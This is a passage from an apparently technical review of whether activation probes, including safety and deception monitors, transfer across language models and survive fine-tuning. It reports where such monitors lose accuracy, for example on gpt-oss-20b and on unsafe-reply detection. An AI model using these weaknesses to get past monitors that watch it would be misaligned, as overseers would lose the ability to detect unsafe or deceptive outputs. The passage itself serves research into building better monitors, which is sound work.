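|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The 1B model's probe does far better on the 70B model than on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the features this probe uses remain useful in larger models, while larger models' probes rely on distinctions that the small model lacks. But a probe that detects which answer the model favours would also do better on a model that gives better answers.

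The two explanations make different predictions for questions the model gets wrong, where a probe that follows the model's answer should score below chance. This matters for deception monitors, which need to work when a model's answer differs from what the model represents as true.

The other tasks have a similar weakness. Some maths problems are hard for every model, so a probe could predict success partly from the problem's difficulty. Bakker and Louizos do not compare their probes with a text-only classifier. That comparison would show how much of the transfer depends on the models' activations.

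### Where transfer fails

Recall falls more than AUROC. At a 10% false-positive rate, moving the anchored probe reduced recall from 82% to 64% on BeaverTails, from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat and from 49% to 39% on maths. That rate is lenient compared with the 1% used in earlier examples. These figures use a threshold set on the new model's test data, so they do not show whether the old threshold would still work.

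The BeaverTails figures are imprecise. Each run tested 200 replies per model, of which only 2–12% were unsafe, or roughly 4 to 24 replies.

The choice of old model also matters. On BeaverTails, an anchored probe from Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.829 on Mistral 7B, but one from Mistral reached only 0.429 on Llama. Transfer between these two models works in only one direction, so their similarity can't fully explain whether it succeeds.

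Bakker and Louizos then tested models from outside the original groups. Trivia probes did well on all of them, but safety probes did not:

| New model | Correct trivia answer | Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.902 | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.936 | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.944 | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The clearest failure was in maths, where probes moved to gpt-oss-20b had an AUROC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model with the same kind of anchor distances reached 0.787. The model's activations therefore do predict whether its solution will be correct, but the moved probes use the wrong combination of distances.

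The gpt-oss-20b model is the only mixture-of-experts model in the maths test, and Bakker and Louizos mention routing as one possible cause. The test can't isolate the effect of routing, because this model also differs from the others in developer, training data and size. It ran with a medium reasoning setting, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the opening of an ordinary solution. Routing did not prevent the trivia probes from transferring to the same model. The probe reads the residual stream, so differences in router geometry need not disrupt it. A better test would compare several dense and mixture-of-experts models trained on the same data in the same way.

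Scores usually drop more when the dataset changes along with the model. Calibrated safety probes scored 0.651 when moved to a new model and from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, and 0.796 in the opposite direction. In maths, probes moved from MATH to GSM8K, which has easier problems, scored 0.705 on a new model. An ordinary probe that stayed on its original model scored 0.630 after the same change of dataset.

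### Anchored probes after fine-tuning

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether anchors prevent staleness, using a set-up based on Duan's benchmark. They trained probes to recognise unsafe XSTest prompts in two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples that included refusals. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC across four updates, two with LoRA and two with QLoRA.

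| Model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

The joined version lost much less than the ordinary probe on both models. But on the 7B model, single-layer anchored probes lost more than ordinary ones after every update, so the improvement may come from combining six layers rather than from anchoring. The test did not include an ordinary probe on the same six layers, which would have separated the two effects.

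The handling of the anchors also suggests that shared coordinates are not the reason for the improvement. These results used anchor activations from before the update. If fine-tuning rotated the activations, their angles to the old anchors would change, and the method would lose the protection it has between models. Running the anchors through the updated model instead did not consistently improve the joined probe. After one LoRA update to the 3B model, the probe's loss rose from 0.036 to 0.065.

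### Learning which layers correspond

Relative depth pairs each layer with exactly one other. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let a small network learn the pairing. Let the rows of $X$ be a prompt's last-token activations at every layer of the monitored model. Their method, MATCHA, predicts the activations $\hat{Y}$ of the model on which the probe was trained:

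$$\alpha(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \hat{Y} = F\big(\alpha(X)\,X\big).$$

Each row of $\alpha$ belongs to one layer of the probe's model and gives the weights for mixing the monitored model's layers. For example, a row of $(0,\ 0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0)$ produces a mixture that is mostly the third layer, with some of the second and fourth. $Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of each row of $Q$. $F$ converts the mixture into the coordinates of the probe's model and is the same function for every layer. The weights depend on $X$, so different prompts can have different layer maps.

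Sudakov and colleagues trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training used about a thousand conversations and no labels for the monitored property. The maps mostly matched early layers with early layers and late layers with late layers, but each layer drew on several neighbouring layers. This pattern was less clear for pairs that included Gemma 2 2B.

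When the researchers kept only the most important layer in each row, the predictions became much worse. This suggests that the correspondence between layers is many-to-many. But they seem to have removed the other layers after the map had learned to use them, which would bias the test. A fairer comparison is with a map trained from the start to use one layer at the same relative depth. For models of similar size, the real activation closest to the one-layer map's prediction belonged to the correct prompt in 72.7% of cases, compared with 83.3% for the full map.

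Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so averaging over a band of them may simply reduce noise. Using a band therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is spread over several layers.

To test monitoring, Sudakov and colleagues took linear probes that detect false answers to trivia questions and applied them to the predicted activations.

| Monitored model, compared with the probe's own | AUROC, same relative depth | AUROC, learned layer map |
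|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Larger | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Smaller | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The learned map gave modest gains in two cases and essentially none when the monitored model was larger. Relative depth is therefore a reasonable first choice, even if the true correspondence is more complicated. The scores are lower than most anchored-probe scores, but the tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better.

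### The same relative depth in different architectures

Some of the earlier evidence for relative depth comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*. They compared Pythia 160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba, a 24-layer model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They trained an SAE on each layer of both models and ran the models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with it.

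A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia usually had its best match around layer $2l$ of Mamba. This could reflect relative depth or, more simply, the number of blocks that come before the feature. Each Pythia layer contains an attention block and an MLP, so both models have 24 blocks in total, and matching features come after about the same number of blocks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require models with different total numbers of blocks.

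The best matches between the two architectures had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds and 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same model. By this measure, changing the architecture made little difference beyond retraining the model. However, each average takes the best match from hundreds of thousands of candidates, which raises all three figures. Both models also learned from the same text, divided into the same tokens.

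The strongest matches were mostly simple features that respond to individual tokens, such as punctuation or digits. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Features for harmful requests or deception are probably more like the complex ones. Correlation also doesn't measure direction.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites more recent evidence from larger models. In a study of several dozen language models, Wolfram and Schein (2025) found similar activation geometry at corresponding relative depths, with the sequence of layers stretched in some models and squeezed in others. Individual components follow this pattern less closely, since the attention heads discussed earlier appeared at quite different relative depths.

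### Why separately trained networks might align

Yamins and Nayebi offer a mathematical explanation for such similarities. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map, a matrix $T$ plus a constant vector $c$, converts one network's activations into the other's without losing information:

$$z^B(x) = T z^A(x) + c \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Strong alignment means that the individual axes also match, apart from their order and scale.

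Their first result shows when weak alignment implies strong alignment. A ReLU changes its behaviour where its input crosses zero, which leaves a kink in the network's output. An affine map can move or stretch the kink but can't remove it. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a ReLU, their kinks must occur on the same inputs, so their axes must match. This holds only for axes that the task uses.

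The second result works backwards from the last layer. If two networks agree at that layer and neither has redundant units, then their axes must also match in the layer before, apart from rare exceptions. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn, a process Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". Harder tasks force a network to use more of its axes, which leaves less room for different solutions. An extended version of the result allows the axes of one layer to be spread over several nearby layers of the other network, much like the bands in the learned layer maps.

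For transformers, the theory predicts strong alignment inside the attention blocks and MLPs but only weak alignment in the residual stream. Consistent with this, ordinary probes on the residual stream failed to transfer between Llama and Mistral, even though both models contained the information. The theory does not guarantee that anchors will work, because an affine map can stretch or shift the space, which alters the angles. The success of anchored probes suggests that many models differ by something close enough to a rotation for some tasks.

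The proofs assume that the networks have no redundant units and that training does not favour the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave testing both assumptions to future work. The zippering argument also assumes that the two networks already agree at the last layer, up to an affine map. Language models from different developers meet this condition only approximately, since they learn from different data and often give different answers.
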